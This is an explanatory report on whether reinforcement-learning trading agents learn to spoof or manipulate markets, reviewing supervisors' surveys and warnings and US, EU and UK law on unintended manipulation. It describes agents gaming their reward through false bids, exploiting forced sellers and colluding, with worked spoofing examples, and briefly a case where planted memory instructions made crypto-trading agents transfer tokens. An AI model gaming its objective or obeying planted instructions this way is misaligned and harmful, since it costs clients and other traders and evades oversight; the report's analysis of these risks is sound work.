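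An agent restricted to one side of the market can still have bad incentives. Aiden's first version aimed at the volume-weighted average price, a common benchmark that averages the prices of all trades in a period, weighted by size. For example, an agent might have to sell 10,000 shares and be rewarded for the amount by which it beats that average. It sells 9,000 at $100.00 while others trade 50,000 at the same price. It then sells the last 1,000 aggressively at an average of $99.95, which pushes the price down to $99.90, and others trade another 50,000 there. The market average falls to about $99.95, while the agent's average is $99.995. The agent has beaten the benchmark by about 4 cents a share, but the client receives $50 less than if it had sold everything at $100.00.

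This agent is hypothetical, and a bank can prevent the behaviour by fixing the selling schedule or rewarding the client's actual proceeds. The example shows that judging the risk requires knowing an agent's reward, permitted orders and limits on timing, not just that it uses reinforcement learning.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Financial Times report. A firm can keep people in charge in this sense and still use a learned execution algorithm. A person can decide to sell a million shares and let a model choose the thousands of orders that carry out the sale, and spoofing happens in the placing of individual orders.

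### What practitioners described in 2026

The industry's own account, *AI in Trading* (2026) from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), is more recent than the AFM's and covers a wider range of firms. The FMSB is a private body in which market participants develop standards of conduct, and the report draws on discussions with its members. It describes firms' practices but does not report how many firms use each one.

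According to the FMSB, trading firms most often use AI to produce an input to a larger system, such as a forecast of prices or trading volume. The AFM found something similar in 2022. Some firms also use AI in the system's logic, for example to choose a trading venue or to split a large order into smaller ones. The FMSB says many of these uses were already in place at scale before the recent advances in AI. As far as the FMSB understands, firms do not use generative AI, which produces new content such as text, to trade directly.

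The FMSB also reports that no market-facing AI operates with full autonomy. Human traders supervise the systems and can intervene, and separate controls check orders before they reach the market. This is useful evidence about how firms limit damage, but a system can fall well short of full autonomy and still choose its own orders. If Byrd's agent had run on an exchange under the watch of a trader who could switch it off, it would not have been fully autonomous, but it could have completed many rounds of spoofing before the trader noticed.

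The controls that the FMSB lists might not stop a false order either. They include price collars, which block orders too far from the market price, and limits on order size and on the firm's total position. The false bid for 10,000 shares in the worked example sits one cent below the best bid, so a price collar would let it through. A size limit of 5,000 would block it, but an agent could learn to post two smaller bids. A position limit might not apply to the bid if it counts only shares the firm has actually bought. These controls limit the losses from a faulty model, but to catch spoofing, a firm has to look at the sequence of orders and cancellations.

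In an illustrative case study, the FMSB considers two firms that use reinforcement learning agents to make markets in corporate bonds. An agent trained to improve its trade execution might discover that placing and quickly cancelling large orders on the opposite side of the book affects its chance of a fill. The FMSB calls for independent controls that can detect such patterns. It describes the behaviour as "conceptually possible", so the case study is not evidence that it has happened.

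Another illustration is harder to reconcile with the FMSB's general picture. A currency dealer adds AI to several parts of its trading system, using reinforcement learning to optimise the execution of orders and adjust the prices it offers to clients. The FMSB says that the system is designed to act on the model's recommendations, but concludes that the AI's decision-making role is limited. By the four tests, a learned component in this system might well be choosing orders, even though it sits in a "module" and its output is checked.

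The FMSB's members also have an interest in the outcome. The review argues that existing rules are a sound basis for governing AI models and that there is no clear need at present for a separate regulatory framework. Its description may still be accurate, and people who run trading systems know things that outsiders cannot. But the review gives no numbers for checking how widely its general statements hold.

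### Trading in the EU and UK surveys

Supervisors have surveyed many more firms but collected less detail about trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, questioned firms alongside some national authorities in the third quarter of 2025, and about 730 replied. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together 1.6 per cent of the total. Only about half of all reported uses were in production, so some of the thirteen may never have placed a live order.

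A count of thirteen uses across the EU seems hard to reconcile with the AFM's finding that a handful of Dutch firms had machine learning in most of their equity and futures algorithms. The difference probably comes more from who answered than from any decline since 2022. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses and the Netherlands only eight. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, and many were investment managers or banks, most of which would have no reason to build a high-frequency trading system.

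The two studies also counted different things. The AFM estimated the share of algorithms with a trained component, while ESMA counted "use cases", and one use case could cover hundreds of algorithms. Some firms may have left out their price predictors because they do not think of a regression as AI. ESMA's count of thirteen therefore cannot be used to estimate how many learned trading systems operate in the EU.

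ESMA's respondents classed 5 per cent of the uses, or roughly 42, as highly autonomous, with the "human out of the loop". These could be in any part of a firm's work, including translation or data processing, so the figure does not show that any of them involved trading.

The latest British figures come from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It had 196 respondents, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire with its detailed section on AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

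| Type of AI agent | Share of firms that had deployed it |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions | 80% |
| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Needs human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, even including plans for the coming year. The natural reading is that at most about nine respondents had agents that trade.

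These figures may not include learned execution algorithms. The most widely deployed agents were for office productivity and coding, which suggests that many respondents had tools based on language models in mind. A trading desk that has used a reinforcement learning algorithm for years may call it an algorithm rather than an agent. If the desk did report it as an agent, it might fall under "predefined rules", because its orders have to respect price and size limits. The 2 per cent with broad autonomy is therefore a poor measure of how common systems that could learn to spoof are.

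The percentage of firms using AI also doesn't show how unevenly they use it. The ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems and 62 per cent of those that firms considered highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If learned trading is similarly concentrated, very few firms could place most of the resulting orders.

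In the British surveys, the share of respondents using AI rose from 75 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent in 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe only the participating firms, not the whole sector. Generative AI made up 56 per cent of the reported systems, and the largest area of use was operations and IT, so the rise is very weak evidence that more firms let a trained model choose orders.

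### What firms may not say, or may not know

All these findings depend on what firms chose to report. Trading firms have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and a firm answering its own supervisor also has reason to present them as well controlled. The AFM's interviewers asked follow-up questions, but they would still have found it hard to discover a system that a firm preferred not to mention. There is no evidence that the Dutch firms concealed anything, but their answers are less reliable evidence than an inspection of the code and training records would be.

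Some firms may also be unable to say accurately what they run. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms that used AI in the 2024 British survey had only a "partial understanding" of it, partly because they got so much of it from other companies. In the 2026 survey, only 24 per cent said they had a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, according to 凤凰网. An investment manager that sends its orders through a broker's execution algorithm may not know whether the broker trained it by reinforcement learning or wrote its rules by hand.

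A larger gap is that a private trader or an unregulated firm can connect a trained agent to a crypto exchange without appearing in any of these surveys. The AFM approached firms it supervises, and the British survey covered regulated firms. ESMA's sample included some crypto service providers, but an exchange's answers about its own use of AI don't cover what its customers run.

This omission matters because such traders may work under conditions that favour learned spoofing. Many crypto tokens trade thinly, and simulated spoofers earned more in thin markets. A small operation may also have no compliance staff to question a profitable strategy. Low figures from banks and established trading firms therefore cannot be assumed to apply to everyone who sends orders to a live market, though none of this is evidence that the omitted traders' agents manipulate markets.

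### Measuring worry instead of deployment

Polls about AI and market abuse can produce far more dramatic numbers. eflow Global, a British company that sells software for detecting market abuse, polled 250 senior compliance professionals. Jefferson's *Bot trader alert*, an article promoting eflow's research, reports that three-quarters of them were worried about bots manipulating markets and covering up their actions, and 21 per cent were "extremely worried".

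These figures show what compliance staff fear. The published results do not cover how many respondents worked at a firm with a learning agent in live trading, or whether any had seen one manipulate a market. A respondent could be worried because of an incident at work, a news story or a sales presentation. eflow's founder cited a demonstration at an AI safety summit in which a bot traded on fictional inside information. The demonstration involved insider trading rather than spoofing and did not take place on a real exchange.

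In another question in the poll, 94 per cent of respondents recognised finance professionals' use of AI bots to manipulate markets as a challenge for the industry. This describes people deliberately manipulating markets with a new tool, so it would fail the test of human authorship even if every respondent had seen a case.

eflow also stands to gain from concern about the problem, since its customers buy surveillance software. But even a poll by a neutral organisation would be a poor guide to deployment, because the people who run a technology are not always the ones who worry about it. The AFM's firms had trained models in most of their equity and futures algorithms, and most were not much concerned that those models might be hard to explain.

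## What supervisors have said, and on what basis

Supervisors can examine orders, question a firm's staff and ask for its testing records, so they should be well placed to tell whether a trading algorithm has learned to manipulate a market. But they may base a warning on academic research, or on what could go wrong if firms used a technology more widely, rather than on something they saw.

The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) contains the most explicit warning, describing how an algorithm could learn to spoof. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives the views of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is guidance for national supervisors and firms on applying existing rules.

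| Body | Date | Claim | Wording | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM | September 2023 | It had not encountered an algorithm learning to manipulate | Reports not having seen it | Firms' descriptions of their models |
| Jonathan Hall, as summarised by the Bank of England | May 2024 | A market of autonomous AI traders would be more efficient but less resilient | "might", "could" | A possible future market |
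| Bank of England | April 2025 | Models learn that market stress is profitable and make it more likely | "might learn" | A scenario with more autonomous models |
| Bank of England | April 2025 | Collusion or manipulation appears without a manager intending it | "might emerge" | Reasoning from how some models learn |
| Bank of England | April 2025 | Autonomous trading models are not in widespread production | "do not yet appear" | Talks with market contacts |
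| ESMA | February 2026 | Small changes to an algorithm add up to a large, untested one | "could accumulate" | Supervisory experience and a 2024 review of firms' controls |
| AFM | April 2026 | A self-learning algorithm finds that spoofing pays | "may discover" | Academic research |
| AFM | April 2026 | Few AI agents trade with full autonomy | "is not widespread" | No figures given |

Only the 2023 entry addresses whether a supervisor had come across a case, and the AFM said then that it had not. It neither repeated nor withdrew that statement in 2026.

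All these bodies oversee British or EU markets, so their statements cannot show what the US supervisors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, have seen on American exchanges. The AFM mentions SEC enforcement, but it concerned a company's misleading claims about its use of AI, not an algorithm's trading.

### Spoofing that an algorithm "may discover"

The AFM describes the same scheme as the worked example, in which a program posts buy orders when its goal is to sell. The program does not assess whether its orders mislead anyone and "merely learns that it works". The AFM calls this an illustrative example and does not identify a firm, market or date.

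The AFM says it bases its warning on academic research on specification gaming, in which an algorithm meets its target by exploiting a gap in how its designers defined success. The bibliography includes a February 2024 presentation by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas on spoofing with learning algorithms. The warning therefore seems to repeat the theoretical and simulation evidence. It adds the AFM's judgement that this research matters for real markets, but it should not count as separate evidence that algorithms have learned to spoof in live markets.

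The AFM's examples also suggest that it knew of no real market episode involving learned spoofing that it was free to publish, because it would probably have used one to illustrate specification gaming. It instead describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, ignored the finish line and drove in circles to collect bonus points. For a different risk, false information that sets off many algorithms at once, the AFM uses a real trading day. In April 2025, an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, went from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent. It fell back when the White House denied the rumour.

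The AFM also warns that building integrity constraints into an algorithm's objective may not remove harmful behaviour, and that later training can weaken the protection. Some of the research behind this discussion concerns language models, including the finding of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more broadly. The AFM applies this finding only where generative AI is part of the trading process, so it is a poor guide to an execution algorithm that only chooses order sizes and prices. Byrd's experiment, in which agents steered away from recognisable spoofing still earned far more than honest traders, is more relevant.

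The AFM also discusses two learned behaviours other than spoofing. Algorithms may settle into tacit collusion, keeping prices favourable to themselves without communicating, because each has learned that undercutting the others only provokes a response. An algorithm may also learn to recognise a pension fund's steady buying and buy ahead of it, which raises the price the fund pays for the rest of its shares. This second strategy requires no false orders or inside information. It may harm the fund without misleading anyone about supply or demand, so a supervisor could confirm that algorithms had learned it without confirming that any had learned to manipulate the market.

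### Models that learn to profit from stress

The Bank of England committee responsible for financial stability warns that if firms gave trading models more autonomy, the models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. They could do this by finding and exploiting weaknesses in other firms' strategies in ways that start or enlarge a price movement.

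That could pay, for example, when a share trades at $100 and a fund that bought it with borrowed money must sell if the price falls to $97. A model borrows 20,000 shares and sells them at an average of $98.50, which pushes the price down to $97. The fund's forced sale then takes the price to $92. The model buys back the shares at an average of $93.50, which pushes the price up to $95, and makes $100,000. Without the forced sale, buying the shares back would have moved the price from $97 to $100, again at an average of $98.50, and the model would have made nothing.

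Every order in this scheme is genuine and executes, so the scheme is not spoofing. It resembles the one in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation, where agents exploited momentum traders. It would also be harder to recognise as manipulation, because a trader who expected the share to fall would place the same orders.

As with other slow schemes, a model would struggle to learn this from live trading alone, because large crises are rare. It could learn more from forced sales in single shares, which are more common. The committee cites scarce data as an obstacle to autonomous trading, since a neural network can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in its training. A model could therefore make a crisis worse by accident well before it learned to cause one for profit.

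The committee also warns that collusion or other manipulation might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness", which is close to the definition of learned manipulation. It reasons that some models keep learning while they interact with other participants, and that people may find it hard to explain what the models do. Both reasons make the outcome plausible, but the committee cites no case or experiment to support the warning. It also notes that existing rules on market conduct, and a British regime that holds individual senior managers accountable, already guard against such behaviour.

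The committee credits Jonathan Hall, one of its external members, with exploring a future market dominated by autonomous AI traders. He did so in "Monsters in the deep?", a speech at the University of Exeter in May 2024. According to the Bank of England's summary, such a market might absorb information better than one shaped by human traders but could be less able to withstand shocks. One reason is that many models might hold similar positions and have to sell at the same time, which is a danger even if none of them manipulates the market.

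Hall's speech and the committee's paper are therefore not independent. The AFM lists both in its bibliography, along with the FMSB's review of AI in trading. The Dutch and British documents both refer to work on AI in capital markets by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities supervisors. The committee also cites a 2020 paper on deep learning and financial stability by Lily Bailey and Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC. The institutions' agreement shows that they take the risk seriously, but it does not mean that each has found its own evidence.

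### What supervisors report having seen

These documents mainly describe the trading systems firms run and how firms control them. The Bank of England's committee based its account of trading models on recent discussions with market contacts. The account covers hedge funds that follow systematic strategies and principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Those that used neural networks mostly placed them inside rule-based systems with a person involved. No single technique generally performed better than the others, which included older statistical methods.

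Some firms were experimenting with neural networks that could trade with minimal human involvement. According to the committee, such a model has to judge what an asset is worth, when to trade and how much, and how other participants are reacting, all while staying within the firm's risk limits and the law. Learning this takes far more good data than learning to predict a price. The committee also says that an unconstrained model could ignore market abuse rules if deployed, but it does not report that this happened in any firm's experiment.

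A year later, the AFM wrote that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and typically remained subject to approvals designed by people. Like the FMSB's similar statement, this is only modestly reassuring, because a system can choose its own orders without being fully autonomous. The AFM also acknowledges that firms may use self-learning algorithms to optimise execution.

The AFM adds that brokers and trading venues' access controls prevent agents from reaching capital markets directly. These safeguards may stop an agent with no owner from opening an account, but a firm can still connect its own agent through its own access. Learned manipulation on a regulated exchange is most likely to arise in that situation.

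The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) similarly record members agreeing, at the October 2025 meeting, that there were few large-scale uses of AI agents in finance generally, not just in trading. The consortium brings together banks, technology companies, academics and officials. Members discussed how AI could spread shocks between firms, but the minutes record no discussion of algorithms learning to manipulate markets. A notice in the minutes says that members' views do not represent those of the Bank or the FCA, so they are not official findings.

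After a flash crash in Nordic share markets in 2022, ESMA worked with national supervisors in 2024 to examine firms' pre-trade controls, which block or flag faulty orders before they reach a market. Most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. The review covered how firms guard against errors, so it does not show whether their algorithms spoof.

### ESMA's guidance on algorithms that change

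The 2026 briefing that followed is non-binding, but parts of it bear directly on learned behaviour. EU rules already require firms to test their algorithms, and to retest them after any material change, so that the algorithms do not contribute to disorderly markets or make abusive practices easier. In the briefing, ESMA lists retraining or modifying a machine learning component among the changes after which retesting would be good practice.

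ESMA also asks firms to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains a model every night, and each update makes its typical bid 1 per cent larger. Each update looks unimportant, but after 250 trading days the bids are about twelve times their original size. If large bids raised the model's reward by misleading other traders, the firm could have a spoofing algorithm without having approved one. ESMA describes gradual change as a general testing problem and does not connect it with spoofing.

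Two law firms have summarised the briefing's guidance on AI. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA wants firms to consider AI in their required yearly self-assessment. When designing pre-trade controls, firms should also consider the risks from trading signals generated by more advanced techniques, such as reinforcement learning. Linklaters reports that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and notes that AI-based trading does not count as a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. Neither summary mentions a case in which an algorithm learned to manipulate a market.

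ESMA probably refers to reinforcement learning because guidance has to cover techniques that firms may adopt, not because it had found the technique causing problems. The same list includes deep learning, neural networks and generative AI, and supervisors would want controls in place before a problem arose.

### How a warning turns into a report of an event

Small changes in wording can turn these statements into news. The AFM's example reads like a finding if "may discover" becomes "discovers". Other passages in the AFM's report would mislead even if quoted exactly. The report opens with two imagined futures, one good and one bad, set ten years ahead. In the bad one, market abuse "emerges endogenously as a collective outcome of millions of self-learning algorithms". Because the sentence is in the present tense, it looks like a description of today's markets when read on its own. The AFM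 says neither future is a realistic endpoint.

The word "spoofed" can also mislead. The AFM lists accepting "spoofed or fabricated authority" among the "demonstrated defects" of AI agents. Here the word refers to someone impersonating a person the agent should obey, not to false trading orders. Someone running a keyword search for AI agents and spoofing could mistake the passage for evidence of market manipulation.

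The report also describes research on crypto-trading agents in which attackers planted false instructions in an agent's stored memory. The agent could then transfer tokens without authorisation, as though this served its original goal. The research is about real security weaknesses in trading agents, but it would fail the test that no person specified the behaviour, because the attacker supplies the harmful plan.

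A supervisor's later summary can also differ from its original findings. In 2026, the AFM cited its 2023 study as showing a shift to "adaptive systems that learn in real-time". The phrase has some basis, because the firms regularly updated their models. But a reader who saw only the 2026 summary could easily take it to mean that the algorithms learned from the results of their own orders, which the AFM had not found.

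The announcement of the EU briefing is another example. In it, ESMA (2026) said the briefing touched on AI because of its "extended use" in algorithmic trading, but gave no figures. A survey ESMA published the same month counted only thirteen such uses, though it missed many of the most likely users.

Headlines leave out even more detail. The article about eflow's poll was headlined "Bot trader alert", which suggests that somebody had caught a bot, but the poll only measured worry. A genuine report of learned manipulation would have to include at least the market, the period and a description of the orders, even if the supervisor withheld the firm's name.

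### Two ways to read official caution

Supervisors may write "might" and "may" because they have seen no cases of algorithms learning to manipulate markets. They have access to orders and firms that outside researchers lack, and the AFM said in 2023 that it had not encountered a case. A supervisor that had found one would also have good reason to publicise it. The AFM wants a debate about whether market monitoring is suited to self-learning algorithms, and one anonymised incident would support its argument better than the example of a boat-racing game. Supervisors do publicise some problems with algorithms, as the FCA did with its 2021 intervention over one firm's trading.

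The other reading is that supervisors would not publish cases of manipulation even if they had seen them. They generally have to keep information about individual firms confidential, and a description could reveal an investigation or teach other traders the method. Even an anonymised account might identify the firm if only a few use the technology. The Bank of England's committee draws on supervisory intelligence but publishes general conclusions. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, sits on the committee, but a paper on financial stability is an unlikely place to disclose a market abuse inquiry. A supervisor could write that manipulation "might emerge" under either reading, so the wording does not show which is right.

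The documents give reasons to doubt an assumption behind both readings, that a supervisor would have recognised a case. In April 2025, the committee listed reports of AI-related incidents among the sources it might use in future, and said it would be important to understand where AI had led to incidents or "near misses". It also warned that the effects of AI might not immediately show up in the market data it usually examines.

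ESMA found that supervisors have difficulty connecting abusive trading with the strategy that produced it, partly because firms do not agree on what counts as one strategy. Some may treat trading across many assets and venues as a single strategy, while others claim to run thousands. When a firm runs several algorithms at once, it may be hard to tell which one was responsible. The AFM also warns that early signs of trouble may go unnoticed if a system varies its timing or spreads its orders across venues.

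A supervisor's silence is stronger evidence that no case has occurred if the supervisor would be likely to recognise a case and mention it. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a case has occurred in a supervisor's market. If the supervisor would recognise 90 per cent of cases and mention 80 per cent of those, silence should lower the estimate to about 22 per cent. If the supervisor would recognise only 20 per cent of cases and mention half of those, silence should lower it only to about 47 per cent.

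These figures are illustrative, but the second set seems closer to the present situation. The AFM's 2023 statement and the committee's account of trading firms both relied on what people in the industry said. A supervisor could provide much stronger evidence by identifying the firms that let learning agents choose orders, searching those agents' orders for manipulative patterns and publishing the result, even if it found none.

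## How the law treats manipulation that nobody intended

To bring a public case over a manipulative pattern, a supervisor must prove that somebody broke a rule. An intent-based rule requires it to prove a person's state of mind, while an effects-based rule requires it to show that the trading gave, or was likely to give, false signals, whatever anyone intended. The United States relies mainly on intent-based rules. The EU and the UK have an effects-based prohibition, alongside criminal offences that require intent. If an algorithm learns to spoof without anyone intending it to, its orders could therefore count as manipulation in the EU or the UK but not in the United States.

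### Intent and recklessness in American law

The narrowest test is in the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures trading. Its ban on spoofing applies only if the trader intended, when placing the order, to cancel it before execution (U.S. Code, 2024). The CFTC decided in 2013 that recklessness is not enough, so a trader who posts a bid without thinking about whether it will stay in the book has not spoofed.

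Two neighbouring provisions are less demanding about intent. One bans trading that "violates bids or offers", which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. Kluchenek (2013) reads this in *Deterring Disruption* as strict liability, so the trader's state of mind is irrelevant. The other bans intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period. Neither would help much against the spoofer in the worked example, which sells at the best available price and can do so at any time of day.

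The CFTC also has a broader rule, Rule 180.1, which applies to intentional or reckless conduct. Congress banned manipulative and deceptive devices in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information* (2021) and told the CFTC to write the detailed rules. Under Rule 180.1, conduct is reckless if it falls so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not know what was happening. Forgetting to run one test would not normally be reckless.

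Rule 180.1 also covers more markets than the anti-spoofing provision, which applies only to trading on exchanges and other venues registered with the CFTC. The rule extends to any sale of a commodity in interstate commerce, which could include the sale of a crypto token on an unregistered exchange.

For shares, the main prohibition is Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a violation requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts have generally accepted severe recklessness as sufficient. Section 9(a)(2) of the same act bans trading that creates the appearance of activity or moves the price, but only if its purpose is to induce others to buy or sell.

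Some of the provisions listed in *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, don't fit its claim that American spoofing law requires proof of an individual's intent to cancel "in all cases". In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that negligence is enough to violate parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, including a ban on practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer of a security. Rule 5210 of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, also describes a disruptive pattern without mentioning intent. In this pattern, a firm repeatedly enters several orders on one side of the market, supply or demand changes, and the firm trades on the other side and then cancels the first orders.

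### False signals in EU and UK law

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation to include orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies. A supervisor does not have to show that anyone meant to mislead or that another trader was misled. The false bid in the worked example fits this definition well.

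A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and that its conduct followed an accepted market practice, one that a national supervisor has formally approved. A firm that did not know why its agent posted the bid would struggle to show either.

Intent still matters in some places. The EU's list of manipulative practices describes spoofing as placing orders that the trader does not intend to execute. National law can also require fault before a supervisor imposes a fine. German law, for example, penalises manipulation only if it was intentional or reckless.

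The criminal offences are narrower. A 2014 EU directive requires the member states it binds to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. The UK kept the Market Abuse Regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, but the main UK criminal offence, in the Financial Services Act 2012, applies only to someone who intended to create a false or misleading impression. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that manipulation must be intentional in the US but not in the UK. This is true of UK regulatory penalties but not of the main criminal offence, which can carry a prison sentence.

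| Rule | State of mind that must be proved |
|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, anti-spoofing provision | Intent to cancel before execution |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness |
| Securities Exchange Act, Section 10(b) | Intent to deceive, or severe recklessness in most courts |
| Securities Exchange Act, Section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12, on false signals | None in the definition |
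| EU criminal offence | Intent |
| UK criminal offence | Intent to create the impression, with further conditions |

### One learned spoofer in both systems

Suppose an American broker trains an execution agent in a simulator whose traders react to the order book, and rewards the agent for the money each sale brings in. On a stock exchange, the agent repeats the sequence from the worked example 4,000 times in five weeks. None of the false bids executes, so the agent makes an extra $80,000. The staff see only a table of profits. In the sixth week, a compliance officer recognises the pattern and the firm switches the agent off.

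Federal prosecutors would have nobody to charge with spoofing. The agent is not a legal person, and a company commits crimes through the acts and intentions of its employees, none of whom intended to place a false order.

If a developer had written in an email in the second week that the agent was pushing the order book around and should stay on, prosecutors would have evidence that a person knew, though from then on the case would be ordinary manipulation. American criminal courts also treat a person as knowing something if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who strongly suspected spoofing and cancelled a review of the orders might therefore be guilty.

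In a civil case, the SEC could try to prove recklessness by looking for signs that the staff must have recognised the danger, such as simulator records showing a large cancelled bid before most sales. Published warnings would also help its case. The Dutch firms in the AFM's study already recognised the risk in 2022, so a firm that released an unrestricted agent in 2026 could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it. A firm that had tested its agent for known forms of spoofing and missed an unfamiliar one would have a much better defence.

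If the agent had traded futures, the CFTC could make the same argument under Rule 180.1. The firm would probably reply that the CFTC was using a general rule to avoid proving the intent that Congress required for spoofing in particular.

Negligence would be easier to prove. The agent was selling, and the people who bought its shares at $100.02 paid more because of the false bid, so the SEC could argue that the practice operated as a fraud on them under Section 17(a). FINRA's pattern rule might also apply, but it refers to several orders on one side of the market, and this agent posts only one large bid at a time.

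The simplest case to bring would be over the firm's controls. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to maintain controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed to ensure compliance with the law. The SEC would have to show that the firm's testing or monitoring was inadequate, but it would not have to show why the agent spoofed. FINRA could bring a similar case under its supervision rule, and the CFTC could bring one against a futures firm registered with it.

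Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can charge a broker with failing to supervise only if a person under the broker's supervision committed a violation. A charge of breaching the Market Access Rule does not require a violation by another person.

If the broker had traded in the EU or the UK, a supervisor could accuse the firm itself of market manipulation. The supervisor would have to prove that the orders came from the firm and were likely to give a false signal, using the size and timing of the bids and the repeated cancellations as evidence. It could do this without the agent's training history, although in a country such as Germany it would also need evidence of fault. Article 12 also covers individuals who take part in a firm's decision to carry out the activity, but a manager who approved the agent without knowing that it spoofed could argue that they took no part in such a decision.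 A criminal case would fail for the same reason as in the United States.

The supervisor could also bring a case over the firm's controls. EU rules require algorithmic traders to have effective systems and risk controls, and to ensure that their trading systems cannot serve a purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. But Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, point out that firms largely assess their own systems. Much of the evidence about whether a firm tested its agent properly would therefore come from the firm itself.

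### The dispute over a gap in the law

Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman ran a benchmark experiment that produced a manipulative agent. They argue that rules based on intent leave a gap when a machine does the manipulating. According to Michigan News Source, Wellman wondered whether developers might have a loophole if they claimed they never programmed an algorithm to manipulate. He wants lawmakers and researchers to find ways to define intent for AI systems.

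Azzutti and co-authors argue more broadly that traditional liability rules are difficult to apply to trading algorithms. A court may ask what a person intended, what they could have foreseen and whether their actions caused the harm. Each question becomes harder to answer when an agent discovers a strategy that a human trader would not have considered. If several people built, trained and maintained the agent, an authority would also have to work out what each contributed.

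The concern is also common among practising lawyers. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises an article by four of the firm's lawyers on how hard it is to prove intent under Section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern on its own. American enforcement authorities have said that existing law is adequate for AI, but Peterson and Nolette doubt this, especially for criminal law, in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025).

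Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that a claim need not fail because an AI system lacks a human-like mind. In their view, the law has never needed direct access to anyone's mind. Courts treat intent as a tool for assigning blame and managing risk, and they routinely infer it from conduct or impute it from one party to another.

A court could hold the owner of a learning agent responsible for choosing its reward and releasing it, but this works better for civil liability than for a spoofing prosecution, which requires an intent to cancel the bids. When a human trader repeatedly cancels large bids just after selling, a court can infer that the trader planned to cancel them. The same pattern from a learning agent doesn't show what its owner planned. Calling the owner's choices an intent to cancel each bid would stretch the words of the statute.

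The other reply is that less demanding rules cover most of the gap. A firm that ignored an obvious danger was reckless, a firm with poor testing broke its control duties, and a European supervisor can act on the false signals alone. The hypothetical case supports much of this, because the broker faces possible liability in both systems even though nobody intended to spoof.

The remaining gap is narrower than talk of a loophole suggests. Unintended manipulation escapes criminal liability almost everywhere. In the United States, a firm also escapes manipulation charges if it was not reckless and, where negligence is enough for liability, not negligent either. Whether this is a defect depends partly on the law's purpose. Punishing a firm that took every reasonable precaution would not make it more careful, though it might discourage it from using such agents at all. But if the firm goes unpunished,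 other traders bear the losses.

Intent-based rules can also discourage firms from investigating their own agents. If intentional spoofing were the only offence, a firm would be safer not studying why its agent cancelled so many orders, because an employee who discovered manipulation and left the agent running would create the missing intent. Control duties reverse this incentive by making the failure to study the agent a violation in itself. If the penalties are large enough, supervision rules therefore encourage firms to look for manipulation, as well as giving prosecutors a fallback when they can't prove intent.

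Some scholars want to change the definition of manipulation. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes replacing the scienter test with one that emphasises harm to the market. In the EU, Article 12 already omits intent for false signals, but the criminal offences still require it. A test based on harm would also need a way to exclude large honest orders. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, found gaps across the EU framework and recommended a clearer definition and stronger liability and enforcement.

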